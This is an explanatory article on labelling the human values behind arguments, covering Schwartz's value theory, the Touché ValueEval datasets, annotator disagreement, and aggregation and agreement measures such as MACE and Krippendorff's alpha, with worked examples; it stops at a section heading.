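# Labelling the human values behind arguments to record why people disagree

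## What does a value label record?

Value annotation means labelling texts with the human values they appeal to, such as security, equality or tradition. Researchers in computational linguistics use it to study debates and social media posts in bulk, and to train software that finds values in new texts. Many of them take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Researchers label values partly because they hope to understand why people disagree. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) begin by asking why people with the same information still disagree about what to do, and point to differences in what people think is worth striving for. They published the first dataset of arguments labelled with values. Touché, a series of open competitions in analysing arguments by computer, then built its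 ValueEval tasks on their work.

One argument in the Touché data supports adopting a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". Two annotators, the people who label the texts, saw different values in the argument. One chose universalism, which covers equality, justice and protection for all people. The other chose achievement and personal security. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) call the two annotators Alice and Bob and suggest a possible reason for each one's choice. Alice may think that a multi-party system gives all people equal opportunities. Bob may think that it deals with problems more effectively than a single party would, and so makes citizens more secure.

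Both readings fit the official definitions. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, the web page that sets out the task, lists arguments for equal opportunities under universalism, arguments for being more effective under achievement, and arguments for a comfortable life under personal security. The page also describes one kind of self-direction as having one's own ideas and counts novelty under stimulation, so an annotator could defend ticking either of those too. Nobody knows what Alice and Bob actually had in mind. The reasons attributed to them are probably a reconstruction, because the task asked annotators only for a yes or a no on each value, and Alice's supposed reason closely follows the wording of Touché's definition.

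Kiesel and colleagues told annotators to imagine asking someone who had made the argument, "Why is that good?" For each value on the list, the annotator judged whether the person might reply "Because it is good to" followed by the value, such as "have equality." A yes therefore means that the value is a plausible justification for the imagined speaker, whether or not the annotator shares the value or finds the argument good.

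In the published files, each argument has a row of ones and zeros, where a 1 means that the argument resorts to the value and a 0 means that it does not. One argument against banning school prayer is that students who want to pray should be free to do so as long as it does not interfere with classes. Its row has a 1 for tradition, universalism, and both kinds of self-direction (thought and action), and a 0 for the other sixteen categories. The row gives no order of importance, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the argument is mainly about religious custom or mainly about freedom.

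### From several answers to one label

Each 1 or 0 in the file combines several people's answers. Merging them into one official label is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose a third annotator, Carol, joins Alice and Bob and ticks achievement and self-direction. Achievement now has two votes out of three and no other value has more than one, so the official label is achievement alone. The finished dataset doesn't show that one of the three annotators thought the argument was about equality and saw no achievement in it. The annotators never wrote down their reasons, and the vote removes the only evidence from which anyone could have guessed them.

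More elaborate methods weigh annotators by their reliability. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces these methods to Dawid and Skene in 1979. They assume that each text has one true label, which nobody observes directly, and that each annotator reports it with some rate of error. Software estimates the error rates and the true labels together. For example, an annotator who is right 90% of the time might answer yes while two who are each right 60% of the time answer no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the relative weight of yes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and that of no is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes therefore has a probability of 0.8, and the method chooses it over the majority's answer. Touché's organisers used a program of this general kind, called MACE. This approach can favour a careful annotator over two careless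 ones, but it cannot treat Alice and Bob as both right, because it assumes that each text has only one true label.

Before merging the answers, researchers usually report how far the annotators agreed. A plain percentage would mislead, because most values are absent from most texts, and two people who answered no to everything would agree perfectly without reading a word. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

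alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For yes/no labels, observed disagreement is the share of paired answers about the same text that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone paired the answers at random, regardless of text. Suppose annotators say yes to a value about 11% of the time. Two answers drawn at random will then differ about 20% of the time (2 × 0.11 × 0.89). If answers about the same text differ 10% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5, even though 90% of the paired answers match. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

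The effect of correcting for chance depends on the task. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, two to each text, by choosing the most prominent of ten values. The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure closely related to alpha, was 0.58. The correction is small because two people choosing among ten values would agree by chance only about a tenth of the time.

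An alpha of 0.5 does not show why the annotators disagreed, because it could result from careless clicking or from two groups of attentive annotators, one reading like Alice and the other like Bob.

The F1 score is the usual measure of how well a classifier (a program that assigns labels) reproduces the labels that count as true. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the program's labels that are right, and recall, the share of the true labels that it finds. For example, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4 give 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.48. In ValueEval the true labels are the aggregated ones. If achievement were the only aggregated label for the multi-party argument, a program that chose universalism, as Alice did, would lose points.

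Perspectivism, a rival to the single official label, holds that differences between annotators can be information worth keeping. Xu and Jurgens describe a gradual shift from treating disagreement as noise to treating it as something to predict. They warn that majority votes may overrule the few people who understand a difficult text and may erase the views of minorities from the data. They trace disagreement to the text, which may be ambiguous; the task, whose instructions may be vague; and the annotators, who bring their own values and backgrounds but also make mistakes. Perspectivists can accept that some differences are meaningless. Homayounirad and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the view, concede that differences in interpretation are hard to tell apart from noise. The argument for keeping individual answers is only that researchers can't investigate which differences are meaningful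 once the answers have been merged.

### Four things called a value

Schwartz, as quoted by Kiesel and colleagues, defines a value as a belief about desirable end states or ways of behaving. The belief holds across situations, and a person ranks it against other values. Only people have beliefs, so "the values of an argument" must be shorthand, and the literature uses the word "value" for at least four different things.

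The official Touché label is meant to record the value that an argument appeals to. Kiesel and colleagues give an example with no stated value: anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to commit it. They say that this argument persuades people only if they connect it with something they already consider good, such as proper behaviour or a safe country, and that the speaker intends them to do so.

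Annotators record a perceived value, meaning the value that one reader sees in the text. Different readers can see different values in the same text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to label posts from the social network X, including one pointing out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who labelled that post saw a strong expression of concern for all people, and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others by appearance, while others saw humility expressed much more weakly. An official label for humility would have to be estimated from these perceptions, and Epstein and colleagues doubt that a single correct answer always exists.

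A held value belongs to a person, whether or not any text expresses it, and psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire. An atheist can recognise an appeal to religious faith, so people can see a value without holding it, but holding it may influence whether they see it. For 8 of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues tested, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post. We cannot tell from the Touché data whether Bob saw achievement and security because he cares about them. Kiesel and colleagues required annotators to be in the United States and to have a good record on the crowdsourcing platform, but gathered no other personal information.

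People's values also need to be ranked before they distinguish one person from another. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) note in *ValuesML* that people share a nearly universal set of values but differ in the importance they attach to each. Almost everyone favours both security and freedom, but people have different value priorities, meaning the order in which they rank such things when they cannot have all of them.

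A cited value is one that a person gives as a reason for their own verdict on the content, such as that it is wrong or offensive, or that they agree with it. Courts routinely produce such reasons. Wyner (2024), in *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments*, observes that trials before several judges often end in a split decision, with the judges differing over the reasons as well as the outcome. Annotation projects collect reasons less often, but *Labels have Human Values* (2026) points to earlier work in which a language model summarised annotators' written justifications into value profiles, short descriptions of what matters to each person. These profiles represented individual perspectives effectively. A cited value may differ from the value a person holds, because people may offer the reason that sounds best or may not know what moved them. Alice's tick for universalism is not a cited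 value, because she was asked how somebody else might justify an argument.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Alice and Bob disagree over which value a text expresses, but they need not disagree about whether its conclusion is right. In the multi-party example, both may want a multi-party system, for different reasons, or both may think it a terrible idea. Their task did not include giving an opinion on this. The dataset does mark each argument as "in favor of" or "against" its conclusion, but the mark describes how the premise bears on the conclusion, not what any annotator thought of either.

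Conversely, two people can give an argument the same value label and disagree about its conclusion. Dana, like Alice, labels the multi-party argument as an appeal to equality. Alice supports the proposal, but Dana opposes it because she expects weak coalition governments and cares more about a stable society than about equal opportunities. Kiesel and colleagues make much the same point with an argument that social media is good for us because it makes life easier, though it may make people less polite. To understand the argument, a reader has to accept that an easy life is generally desirable, and the label covers only that step. To agree with the argument, the reader must also prefer an easy life to politeness.

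Even a record of people's priorities may not explain why they disagree. Alice and Dana could rank equality and stability in the same order and still disagree about what a multi-party system would do. In the crowd-written collection this argument comes from, some writers expect more parties to bring compromise and others expect deadlock, which is a dispute about consequences as much as about values. Scharfbillig and colleagues also warn that people who share values can interpret the same policy in opposite ways. Their labels therefore also mark whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained, so an article praising a policy for securing freedom and democracy is labelled differently from one attacking the same policy as a threat to safety. This mark still doesn't record what a reader thinks of the policy.

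Researchers in this field aim to do more than describe arguments. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, open by asking why one person finds an argument more persuasive than another person does. One reason, they say, is the values people hold and the priority they give them, for instance whether privacy should count for more than a safe country. This claim links people's own values to their verdicts on arguments, but the dataset records perceived values, merged into an estimate of what each argument appeals to. It contains neither the annotators' own priorities nor their opinions of the arguments. The claim may well be true, but testing it requires records that link a person's verdict on a text to the values that same person sees in it, holds or cites.

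Value labels may explain why raters, the people who judge moral content, disagree. If they do, someone who knows a text's value labels and something about its readers' values should be able to predict who will object to it better than someone who knows only the text.

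## Which values are on the list?

To predict readers' objections from value labels, researchers need a list of values that can describe both texts and people. Most researchers in this field start from Shalom Schwartz's list, which he designed for questionnaires. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), he asked what people value, whether one list could cover it all, whether the values mean the same thing to different groups, and how they relate to one another.

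Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, gives the full five-part definition that Kiesel and colleagues quote. A value is a belief about what is desirable that holds across situations, guides how people choose or judge actions, people and events, and has a rank among other values. Security and independence are values by this definition, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

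Schwartz derived ten values from three facts of human life: people have biological needs, they must coordinate with one another, and their groups must survive. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that might hurt others. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the ten values into 19.

| Original value | What it aims at | Values in the 2012 version |
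|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction: thought; self-direction: action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Power: dominance; power: resources; face (one's public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Security: personal; security: societal |
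| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Conformity: rules; conformity: interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence: caring; benevolence: dependability |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and nature | Universalism: concern; universalism: nature; universalism: tolerance |

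The narrower values can separate motives that the broad ones combine. Schwartz and colleagues describe research in Italy, Spain and Germany on what people expected immigration to do to their country. In all three countries, people who cared more about social order (societal security) expected worse consequences, but how much they cared about their own safety (personal security) made no difference.

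### The circle

The table follows the order of Schwartz's circle, where the table's last value, universalism, is next to its first, self-direction. Schwartz placed the values according to how well someone can pursue two of them at once. Seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping people in need, so achievement and benevolence are far apart. Accepting inherited customs discourages people from seeking novelty, so tradition is opposite stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are close together because both involve behaving in ways that one's close group approves of.

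The values in the circle fall into four groups, which researchers call higher-order values, and these form two opposing pairs. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-transcendence, or concern for others (universalism and benevolence), conflicts with self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) maintains that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

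Neighbouring values on the circle overlap in meaning, and Schwartz himself called his way of dividing it "arbitrary" in 1992. If one annotator chooses tradition for a text and another chooses conformity, they may therefore have read it in nearly the same way. Alice and Bob disagree more over the multi-party argument, because universalism and achievement are on opposite sides of the circle.

Opposite values can still appear in one argument. The argument against banning school prayer is labelled with both tradition and self-direction of thought, which Schwartz and colleagues expect to conflict strongly. Both labels are reasonable, because the speaker is defending students' freedom to follow a tradition. The circle shows which values a person finds hard to pursue together, so an unusual pair of labels is not necessarily a mistake.

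### What the surveys support

The evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires about held values. For the 1994 paper, Schwartz and local researchers surveyed 25,863 people in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. Each person rated 56 specific values, such as equality and social order, as guiding principles in their life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). For each of 97 samples, a program drew a map of the values. Two values are close on the map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. Schwartz then checked whether the specific values clustered into the ten predicted regions, and whether the regions came in the predicted order.

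The two broad oppositions held up very well, with openness to change opposing conservation in 96 of the 97 samples and self-enhancement opposing self-transcendence in 94. All ten values formed separate regions in only 29% of samples, though the values that merged in the others were usually neighbours. Only ten samples matched the predicted order exactly, and Schwartz concluded that the precise order is not universal. He also looked for an eleventh value, spirituality, but rejected it because it formed a separate region in only 42% of samples.

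The evidence for the 19 values is similar. Schwartz and colleagues could tell them apart in data from 6,059 people in ten countries, but benevolence and universalism were in the reverse of their predicted order in all 15 samples. Later studies with a revised questionnaire fit the theory better. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2022) reports that the 19 values were in exactly the predicted order across the groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recovered all 19 from the answers of 9,590 people in China.

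Schwartz also claims that people share these values but rank them differently. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports that people recognised the ten values in almost all of 63 nations. According to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but the average priorities of most societies are similar. Researchers therefore can't infer much about an annotator's priorities from their country and have to ask. They usually subtract each person's average rating from that person's score for each value. If two people both rate security at 5, but one's average rating is 4 and the other's is 6, security is a high priority only for the first.

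### Criticisms of the circle

Some critics doubt that questionnaires can tell ten values apart. Knoppen (2009) notes in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* that early factor analyses, which test whether answers group together as a theory predicts, distinguished the values poorly. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes studies of a 21-question version used across Europe that could separate only seven values. Even for those seven, comparing countries' averages may not be meaningful.

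Schwartz and colleagues reply that the questionnaires are at fault. To cover a broad value, Schwartz had chosen varied questions, which correlated weakly with one another and overlapped with neighbouring values. Narrower values allow more uniform questions. Using narrower values helped, although the team had to drop nine of its 57 questions before the 19-value model fitted acceptably.

Strack and Dobewall argue in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* that Schwartz's circle of values is an ellipse in poorer European countries. Schwartz later helped to confirm the pattern in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018), which analysed ten surveys covering 104 countries. In most countries, the main division was between values focused on oneself (openness and self-enhancement) and values focused on other people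 and society (self-transcendence and conservation). A clear opposition between growth (openness and self-transcendence) and self-protection (self-enhancement and conservation) appeared only in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people struggling to meet basic needs are less able to pursue growth, so their values vary in fewer ways.

They also found that openness and self-transcendence, which are neighbours on the circle, tend to correlate negatively. They defend the theory by arguing that it predicts only the order of the correlations, with neighbours correlating more positively, or less negatively, than opposites. This is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to refute. The negative correlation may also be partly a product of the method. Subtracting each person's average rating forces their scores to balance around zero, which pushes the correlations between the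 four groups downwards.

A pattern across thousands of people also may not hold for any one of them, which matters because explaining one rater's verdict depends on that rater's own priorities. The evidence that the circle holds for individuals is fairly good. Rudnev and colleagues cite a study by Gollan and Witte in which the circle fitted the answers of more than 70% of individual Europeans quite well, though less well in southern and eastern Europe. They also cite work by Borg, Bardi and Schwartz that found the circle in almost every individual in several British, American and Iranian samples.

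### From 19 values to 54

Kiesel and colleagues wanted annotators to judge something more concrete than "universalism", so they used specific values like those in survey questions. They took 45 from Schwartz's work, then used a sample of their arguments to compare his list with three others and added nine values it lacked. The other lists were Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey of 36 values; the Life Values Inventory, which has 14 values for use in counselling; and the World Values Survey, an international poll that began in 1981.

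The additions are privacy, courage, being intellectual, being loving, behaving properly, having a comfortable life, keeping one's family secure, being logical and having an objective view. Some turned out to be common. For example, annotators found the value of having a comfortable life in about a fifth of the American arguments, making it the third most frequent of the 54 values there.

Seven of the nine fitted into Schwartz's 19 categories. Kiesel and colleagues could not directly connect the other two, being logical and having an objective view, with the universal needs from which Schwartz had derived his values. They therefore created a twentieth category, "universalism: objectivity", for arguments that appeal to truth, evidence or unbiased thinking. They placed it between tolerance, which involves looking outward to other people, and self-direction of thought, which involves thinking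 freely. This placement is plausible, but it is based on the meanings of the words rather than on a map of survey answers. When local researchers added "clever" to the 1994 questionnaire, it fell under achievement, and "logical" might too. A list meant for arguments still needed to include objectivity, since annotators found an objective view in about 13% of the American arguments and logic in about 8%.

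The names of the 54 values begin with "be" or "have", which makes them easy to fit into a sentence. This follows Rokeach's distinction between ways of behaving (be helpful) and end states (have equality). The distinction probably doesn't matter much. Schwartz didn't find it in his maps, and when 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values in both forms, the wording made almost no difference.

The taxonomy has four levels, which are easiest to see by following one value upwards:

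- **Value (54):** have equality, the only value that appears on all four source lists.
- **Category (20):** universalism: concern, which also contains being just and having a world at peace.
- **Higher-order value (4):** self-transcendence.
- **Base dichotomies (2):** social rather than personal focus, and growth rather than self-protection.

This is Alice's reading of the multi-party argument. Bob's reading starts with the value of being capable, which falls under achievement, then self-enhancement, and finally personal focus. Achievement counts as both growth and self-protection, because people may seek success either to confirm their capabilities publicly or to win admiration and power. The higher levels are simpler but lose a lot of detail. For example, freedom of thought and wealth both fall under personal focus.

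### Moral foundations

The main rival list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop. It describes moral judgment in terms of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe the foundations as intuitions that people typically feel when they think someone has done wrong, for instance by harming or betraying another person. Schwartz's values also cover goals that are not specifically moral. For example, the argument that holidays should be longer because people would enjoy them appeals to hedonism, which is one of Schwartz's values, but to none of the five foundations.

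This narrower scope can be an advantage for researchers who study why people find a text offensive. They may care more about perceived wrongs than about pleasure or ambition, and some give raters questionnaires about the foundations. But the theory has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle. Its supporters often group care and fairness as protecting individuals, and the other three as binding groups together, but they do not arrange the foundations by how much pursuing one conflicts with pursuing another. Scharfbillig and colleagues prefer Schwartz's theory partly because the circle gives them predictions to test.

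They also consider Schwartz's theory better supported across cultures, citing hundreds of samples from over 80 countries, and call the evidence for moral foundations "more mixed". But they were explaining their own choice of theory, and they don't mention that Schwartz's circle of values is flatter in poorer countries. Schwartz's theory has also been tested more. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires used in different cultures, found 34 articles that measured Schwartz's values and ten that measured moral foundations. Overall, Schwartz's broad oppositions seem to have strong support across cultures, but the finer structure of both theories is less well supported.

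Kiesel and colleagues object that the foundations are hard to apply consistently. When Kobbe and colleagues tried to label arguments with them in 2020, people often disagreed about which ones applied. Kiesel and colleagues blame the vagueness of the foundations, and Schwartz's broad values have the same problem.

### Lists made for one debate

A list can also come from the debate itself. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues developed a method for this called Axies. They used comments by Dutch citizens in two public consultations: about 59,000 on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and about 3,000 on one municipality's energy policy.

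Three people first work separately, each reading one comment at a time and writing down a name and keywords for any value behind it. Software picks comments as different as possible from those the group has already seen, so nobody has to read all 59,000. Each person stops when new comments no longer change their list, which took a little over an hour on average. The three then meet to merge their lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values, and write a defining goal for each value that remains. The COVID-19 lists included mental health and economic security, and the energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence.

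Liscio and colleagues compared these lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two policy experts judged each debate's Axies values more useful than Schwartz's for making decisions in that debate. Crowdworkers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the COVID-19 ones. But when they labelled 100 comments from each consultation, they applied the Axies values more often and agreed on them more. Agreement was low for every list, and poor for most of Schwartz's values. The comparison used Schwartz's ten broad values, so it can't show whether the Axies values did better because they came from the debate or because they were more specific. The difference might have been smaller with Kiesel's 54 values.

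Axies also has drawbacks. Two groups working from the same collection of comments produced different lists. For example, "fairness" on one energy list corresponded to "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" on the other. Some entries are hardly values in Schwartz's sense. "Distrust" meant that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf, which is closer to a political opinion than to a goal that holds across situations. Crowdworkers rated it the least clear of all the Axies values. The lists also lack a circle showing which values conflict, though Liscio and colleagues suggest building one.

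A fixed list lets researchers compare different debates, and compare the values in texts with the values people hold. Of Kiesel's 54 values, 41 correspond to items in the World Values Survey, which has data on people's priorities in 51 territories. Researchers can also give readers one of Schwartz's questionnaires and compare the answers with the labels on any text. With Axies, they would need new questions for every debate, such as whether landscape preservation matters more than energy independence. The extra work may be worthwhile for a single debate, because researchers can't tell from a high score for "universalism: nature" whether someone would oppose a wind farm to protect the landscape or support it to reduce pollution.

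## How are texts labelled, and how far do annotators agree?

Kiesel and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, to check 5,270 arguments against each of 54 values. At least three workers labelled each argument in the resulting dataset, Webis-ArgValues-22. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues later expanded it to 9,324 arguments for the 2023 ValueEval competition and named the larger version Touché23-ValueEval. For the 2024 competition, Touché used labels from the ValuesML project, in which researchers who study values marked up news articles and party manifestos. Agreement between annotators was moderate in all three datasets, though the published figures don't all measure the same thing.

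### One argument, 54 questions

Each argument has a conclusion, a premise that gives a reason, and the premise's stance (for or against the conclusion). In one example, the conclusion is "We should adopt an austerity regime", and the premise in favour is that austerity would help to reduce the country's deficit. The argument's value labels are having no debts, having a stable society and being responsible.

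Nearly all the arguments (5,020) came from an existing collection in which crowdworkers had argued for and against 71 controversial proposals. Kiesel and colleagues used only arguments that at least half of the people checking them thought good enough for a speech. The other 250 came from an African news site (50), an Indian website that helps readers prepare for group discussions (100) and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site (100).

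Annotators answered the "Why is that good?" question with a yes or a no for each of 54 values, one at a time. Each value came with a description and examples. Each annotator saw the values in a different random order, which stayed the same across arguments so that the annotator could get used to it.

The instructions said that one to five values were typical and that annotators should avoid choosing more than ten. The American arguments received about four each. That number partly reflects the instructions, so it isn't good evidence of how many values people usually appeal to.

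Annotators spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. They earned $8.12 an hour on average, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25. Kiesel and colleagues had first limited each worker to three tasks and checked the results by hand. They rejected 154 submissions (5%) because the workers had ignored the instructions, then chose 27 annotators to do most of the labelling.

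### How MACE merges the answers

Kiesel and colleagues used MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) to merge the annotators' yes/no answers, of which there were about 850,000. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed this program to deal with workers who try to earn more by clicking without reading (*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, 2013).

MACE assumes that every question has one true answer and that an annotator who tries will always find it. An annotator who isn't trying is "spamming", or choosing an answer that has nothing to do with the text. The program gives each annotator a trust score, the probability that they are trying on any given question. It also estimates how each annotator answers when spamming, such as clicking "no" nine times out of ten.

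The true answers and the trust scores are both unknown at the start, so the basic version of MACE begins by guessing the scores at random. It uses these scores to estimate the true answers, uses those answers to improve the scores, and repeats this 50 times. It does 100 such runs in total, each from new random guesses, and keeps the solution that makes the annotators' actual answers most probable.

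Suppose Alice says an argument appeals to equality, and Bob and Carol say it doesn't. Alice's trust score is 0.9, while Bob's and Carol's are 0.5. When spamming, all three click "no" nine times out of ten.

- **If the true answer is yes**, Alice says yes with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Bob and Carol say no only when they are spamming, so each does so with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
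- **If the true answer is no**, Alice says yes only when she is spamming, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Bob and Carol each say no with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

MACE starts by treating yes and no as equally likely, so the weight of yes is 0.91 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.184 and the weight of no is 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.009. This gives yes a probability of about 95%, so the official label is yes, even though only Alice said yes and the other two annotators said no. If Bob had given the only yes, the probability of yes would have been about 32%, and the official label would have been no.

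Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had provided correct answers. It was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on two of them. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, MACE recovered the experts' answer 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the vote. The gain was one percentage point in a task about the order of events, and both methods scored 99% in a task about the meanings of words. The merged labels in Webis-ArgValues-22 cannot be checked this way, because nobody has an independent list of correct values.

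Hovy and colleagues admit that annotators who try still sometimes answer incorrectly. Some earlier programs allow for attentive annotators with consistent biases, but MACE doesn't, to keep the model simple. Kiesel and colleagues ran MACE separately for each value. If Alice often sees appeals to equality that Bob and Carol don't, MACE will tend to lower her trust score for equality, as it would for someone who clicked at random.

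The team also corrected the labels of 48 arguments by hand. MACE had assigned more than ten values to each, and the team kept only the five to seven most prevalent.

### What an alpha of 0.49 means

Kiesel and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each value, and the average was 0.49. In the merged labels for the American arguments, a value appears in about 8% of arguments on average. If each annotator finds a value that often, an alpha of 0.49 implies that two annotators agree on whether it is present about 92% of the time.

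That sounds impressive until one looks at the yeses. In 1,000 arguments, the two annotators' answers would look like this:

| | Second annotator says yes | Second annotator says no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator says yes | 42 | 38 |
| First annotator says no | 38 | 882 |

The first annotator found the value in 80 arguments, and the second found it in only 42 of those (53%), though this is well above the 8% expected by chance. The high overall rate of agreement comes mostly from the 882 arguments in which neither annotator found the value.

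For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether particular values, rights and duties were relevant to 100 situations. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to alpha that corrects for chance agreement among several annotators, was only 0.073. Kappa was low because one answer was so common that pairing answers at random would have produced nearly as much agreement.

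Correcting for chance can also make agreement look too low when one answer is much more common than the others. In the word-meaning task that Hovy and colleagues used, nearly all the annotators were right nearly all the time, yet their kappa scores were low. An alpha of 0.49 therefore does not prove that the annotators were careless, but it does mean that one annotator's yes is a poor predictor of whether another will say yes.

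Kiesel and colleagues think most of the disagreement arose because judging 54 values at once is difficult. Annotators sometimes confused values despite the descriptions, and the team suggests training future annotators on the most disputed arguments. The explanation is plausible, because three seconds is a short time to decide whether an argument appeals to being compliant, behaving properly or both.

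Such confusion can affect the broader categories too. Being compliant and behaving properly both belong to "conformity: rules", so if one annotator chooses the first and another chooses the second, they agree about the category. But the team merged the annotators' answers for each value before adding the categories. Under a majority vote, each value would have one vote out of three and be dropped, so the argument would lose the category that two annotators agreed on. MACE could produce the same result.

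The long list is probably only part of the explanation. Liscio and colleagues had found poor agreement on most of Schwartz's values with a list of only ten. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) describes a later project in which annotators used the 54 values and the researchers grouped them into 20 categories for analysis. Agreement was still relatively low on values, and also on sentiment and emotion, which don't involve a list of values, but it was high on the topic of the text. People seem to agree more easily on what a text is about than on questions that need more interpretation.

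Three annotators may also be too few. Epstein and colleagues measured how similarly people rated the values in social media posts, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlation was 0.20 between two people's ratings, and 0.26 between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The second correlation rose as more people rated the post, particularly beyond three or four. Readers do share some perceptions of a post's values, but it takes several readers to detect them.

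### Twice as many arguments

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept most of the existing arguments and collected 4,780 more for annotation. Of the 9,324 arguments in the new dataset, 7,368 still came from the crowd-written collection. Another 1,098 came from the Conference on the Future of Europe, a website where citizens debated proposals for the European Union. The Indian website contributed 399, Zhihu 100 and *New York Times* editorials 80. The last 279 came from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of sermons, letters and sayings attributed to Ali ibn Abi Talib, an early Islamic leader. The 50 African arguments are not in the new dataset.

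Thirteen of the 27 original annotators returned and answered the same 54 questions. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report an "overall" alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.49 earlier, but they don't explain how they calculated it, and it may be a different statistic. The earlier figure is an average of 54 separate alphas, so being neat and tidy, which almost never appears, counts as much as being just, which appears in about a quarter of arguments. If the later figure pools all the answers, common values count for much more. The new texts may also have been harder to label, since the premises from the European debates average about 40 words, twice as long as the crowd-written ones. Agreement probably didn't improve, but we can't tell from these two figures how much it fell.

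MACE also produces a confidence estimate for each merged answer, which the team used to decide which labels to check. One of the paper's authors, an expert on human values, reviewed 727 arguments. These were all 359 from the Nahj al-Balagha and the *New York Times*, plus others for which MACE estimated the chances at close to 50:50. The expert changed labels where necessary, but Mirzakhmedova and colleagues don't report how often.

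The Islamic texts and editorials needed extra attention because their conclusions often mention values, which confused some annotators. One conclusion is "We should secretly give our help to the poor". The premise against it is that giving openly encourages other people to give. An annotator could easily tick "be helpful" because of the conclusion, but annotators are supposed to label the values the premise appeals to.

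The review may well have corrected many mistakes, but for some of the arguments that divided annotators most evenly, the official label now depends on one person's judgment. Those arguments would especially interest someone studying why readers disagree.

### What nobody asked the annotators

Neither crowdsourced dataset records the annotators' own values, backgrounds or verdicts. The datasets also don't record how annotators would rank the values they ticked, though Kiesel and colleagues suggest ranking as a next step.

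Because of these omissions, nobody can use the Touché arguments to repeat Epstein and colleagues' test of whether people's own values affect what they see. *Taking a SEAT* at least reports its annotators' demographics.

Kiesel and colleagues hired annotators only in the United States, to make sure they could read English well. These annotators therefore also labelled arguments from China, India and a medieval Islamic text. The team explained unfamiliar terms where necessary, such as China's "996" system of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, but both papers warn that Western annotators may misinterpret the values in texts from other cultures. A high alpha wouldn't rule this out, because all three annotators could misread a text in the same way.

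Some of the arguments that annotators read were also far removed from the original text. The researchers took premises from a Farsi translation of the Arabic Nahj al-Balagha, condensed many of them and worked out the conclusions themselves. They then used software to translate the arguments into English, and native Farsi speakers checked the results. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues don't claim that any part of the dataset represents the culture it came from. They included the texts mainly to test whether software trained on other arguments could handle unfamiliar ones.

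### Experts reading whole articles

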